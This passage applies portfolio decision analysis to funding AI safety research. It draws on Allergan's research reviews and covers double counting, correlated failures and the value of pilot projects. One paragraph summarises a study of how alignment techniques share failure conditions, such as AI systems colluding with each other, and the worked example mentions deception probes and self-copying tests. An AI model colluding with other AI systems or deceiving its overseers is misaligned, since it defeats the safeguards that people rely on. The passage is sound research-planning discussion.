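Phillips helped the pharmaceutical company Allergan review its research portfolio every year for eight years. At the start, neither the projects nor the areas were well defined, and sorting the projects into five areas, such as skin care and the front of the eye, took considerable work. Each September, a group that included senior managers spent two days scoring the projects and comparing their value for money.

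In 2003, the criteria were financial value, unmet medical need, protection of the existing business, contribution to the company's future direction, and probability of success. The group also judged the weights that made scores from different areas comparable. Phillips and Bana e Costa illustrate how a group can set such weights with a hypothetical case that combines several real projects. Participants imagine that all of an area's projects succeed and judge how much they care about the combined result. The facilitator reminds them to consider how many projects the area contains and how well they score. This procedure directly tries to make people allow for breadth, but the experiments on embedding suggest that they may still allow too little.

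One of the reviews left three current front-of-the-eye projects outside the affordable set. In another area, the set included two new proposals but excluded a current project. When the group considered keeping one of the excluded projects, the software identified two others that would have to be dropped. About a month after the 2004 review, Allergan cancelled a particularly costly project whose benefits had come to look marginal.

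Phillips and Bana e Costa also analysed 20 models from their work with organisations. On average, switching to the best portfolio at about the same cost would have raised the portfolio's value by 30%. Participants scored the value themselves, so the figure shows that spending didn't match their judgements, not that the new projects turned out better. Allergan's portfolio moved closer to the best one available over the years, again by the company's own scores, but there was no similar company without the process to compare it with.

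Liesiö and colleagues say there are few systematic studies of what makes portfolio decision analysis succeed. *Value of Information in Portfolio Decision Analysis* compares strategies on simulated projects and finds that disciplined ranking by value per unit of cost often adds more than the more expensive step of refining the estimates. In practice, the estimates still come from human judgement, and Fasolo, Morton and Winterfeldt (2011) warn in *Behavioural Issues in Portfolio Decision Analysis* that common biases can interfere with the process.

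### Double counting and dependence

Removing overlapping entries prevents a funder from paying for probes twice, but the funder may still count the same benefit twice when two projects overlap in what they achieve. Suppose debate would catch everything that probes catch, so together they do 15 units of good instead of 23. The chosen portfolio then does 29 units. Replacing debate with cyberattack tests raises this to 30 and saves $1 million.

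Two projects can also be worth more together than separately, like a probe and a procedure for acting on its warnings. Phillips and Bana e Costa recommend putting such projects in one package. Criteria can overlap too. Morton and Fasolo call criteria that aren't independent a serious trap for analysts who add up scores. A funder that scores both "prevents deception" and "prevents loss of control" may credit a probe twice for the same effect.

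*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much dependence between failures could matter in AI safety. Suppose ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and a disaster requires all of them to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is still 10%, and using all ten gives no more protection than using one.

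Dung and Mai then judged how seven alignment techniques would cope with seven conditions that could make them fail, such as AI systems colluding with each other. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation (training a strong model under a weaker supervisor) shared almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering, an interpretability method that reads and changes a model's internal representations, mostly had different ones. This is evidence against the overlap imagined above, although representation engineering isn't the same as a deception probe. They call their analysis highly exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measured failure rates.

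In the review by Liesiö and colleagues, 23% of the articles modelled interactions between projects. Experts usually have to estimate these interactions because hard data are rare. In three supply-chain applications with 13 or 14 strategies each, interviews with two to five executives identified between 6 and 21 cost savings from combining pairs of strategies. Phillips and Bana e Costa found that dependencies usually matter little in practice, so they model only the few that change the result. Dependencies may matter more in AI safety, where developers often combine safeguards because any one could fail.

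### What comparability costs

Matching levels takes a lot of expert time. If a funder divided each of the 105 sub-areas in the 2025 survey into five projects and scored each project on five criteria, one expert would need nearly 90 hours to give all 2,625 scores at two minutes each. Liesiö and colleagues think portfolio decision analysis works best with 10 to 100 options, because experts find it hard to judge every option in a larger set.

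Scoring is only part of the work. Phillips and Bana e Costa allow senior staff at least two weeks to think about the results, and say building trust in the process can take two to three years. Some people may never accept the process. *Healthcare prioritisation at the local level* (2011) reports that local health planners find cost-effectiveness analysis hard to use, partly because they consider some of its assumptions ethically unacceptable. In *Portfolio decision quality*, Keisler (2011) discusses a common rule of thumb, which is to keep improving a decision until the next improvement is no longer worth the effort. For a small grant, that point may come very early.

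Narrow packages can also hide the value of learning. Suppose a $1 million pilot does no good by itself but reveals whether a $5 million interpretability project will do 40 units of good or none, and both are equally likely. Scored alone, the pilot comes last. Without the pilot, the larger project would do an expected 4 units per $1 million. With it, the funder pays for the larger project only half the time, so it spends $3.5 million on average for an expected 20 units. That is 5.7 units per $1 million, which is better value than debate. The funder will see this only if it scores the pilot and the later decision together, as some portfolio models do.

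The same problem affects training researchers and building up a field, because many of the projects that would benefit don't exist yet. Allergan had a similar problem when it judged projects only by financial value, probability of success and cost, which favoured safe, short-term improvements over innovation. In 2000 it added "future value" as a criterion, and the balance of projects in its best portfolio changed. A safety funder could do the same, or set aside part of its budget for training and field-building. Either way, somebody has to decide how much future value is worth, and people can easily claim a great deal of it for a broad agenda.

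### When a mismatch does no harm

A funder doesn't have to fix every mismatch. With $3 million, the funder in the example would make the same two grants, to probes and biological-weapons tests, whether it ranked the five options by what $1 million would do, looked for the best project in each area, or used portfolio decision analysis. With $21 million, it could pay for all seven projects, so their order wouldn't matter.

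Rough estimates can also settle some decisions early. With $6 million, self-copying tests would get no grant even if they did three times as much good as expected, and probes would still get one if they did 40% less. Liesiö and colleagues describe charts that sort projects this way, from "must do" to "must die", so that experts can concentrate on those in between. In the meetings that Phillips and Bana e Costa ran, many disagreements about the scores made no difference to the overall result.
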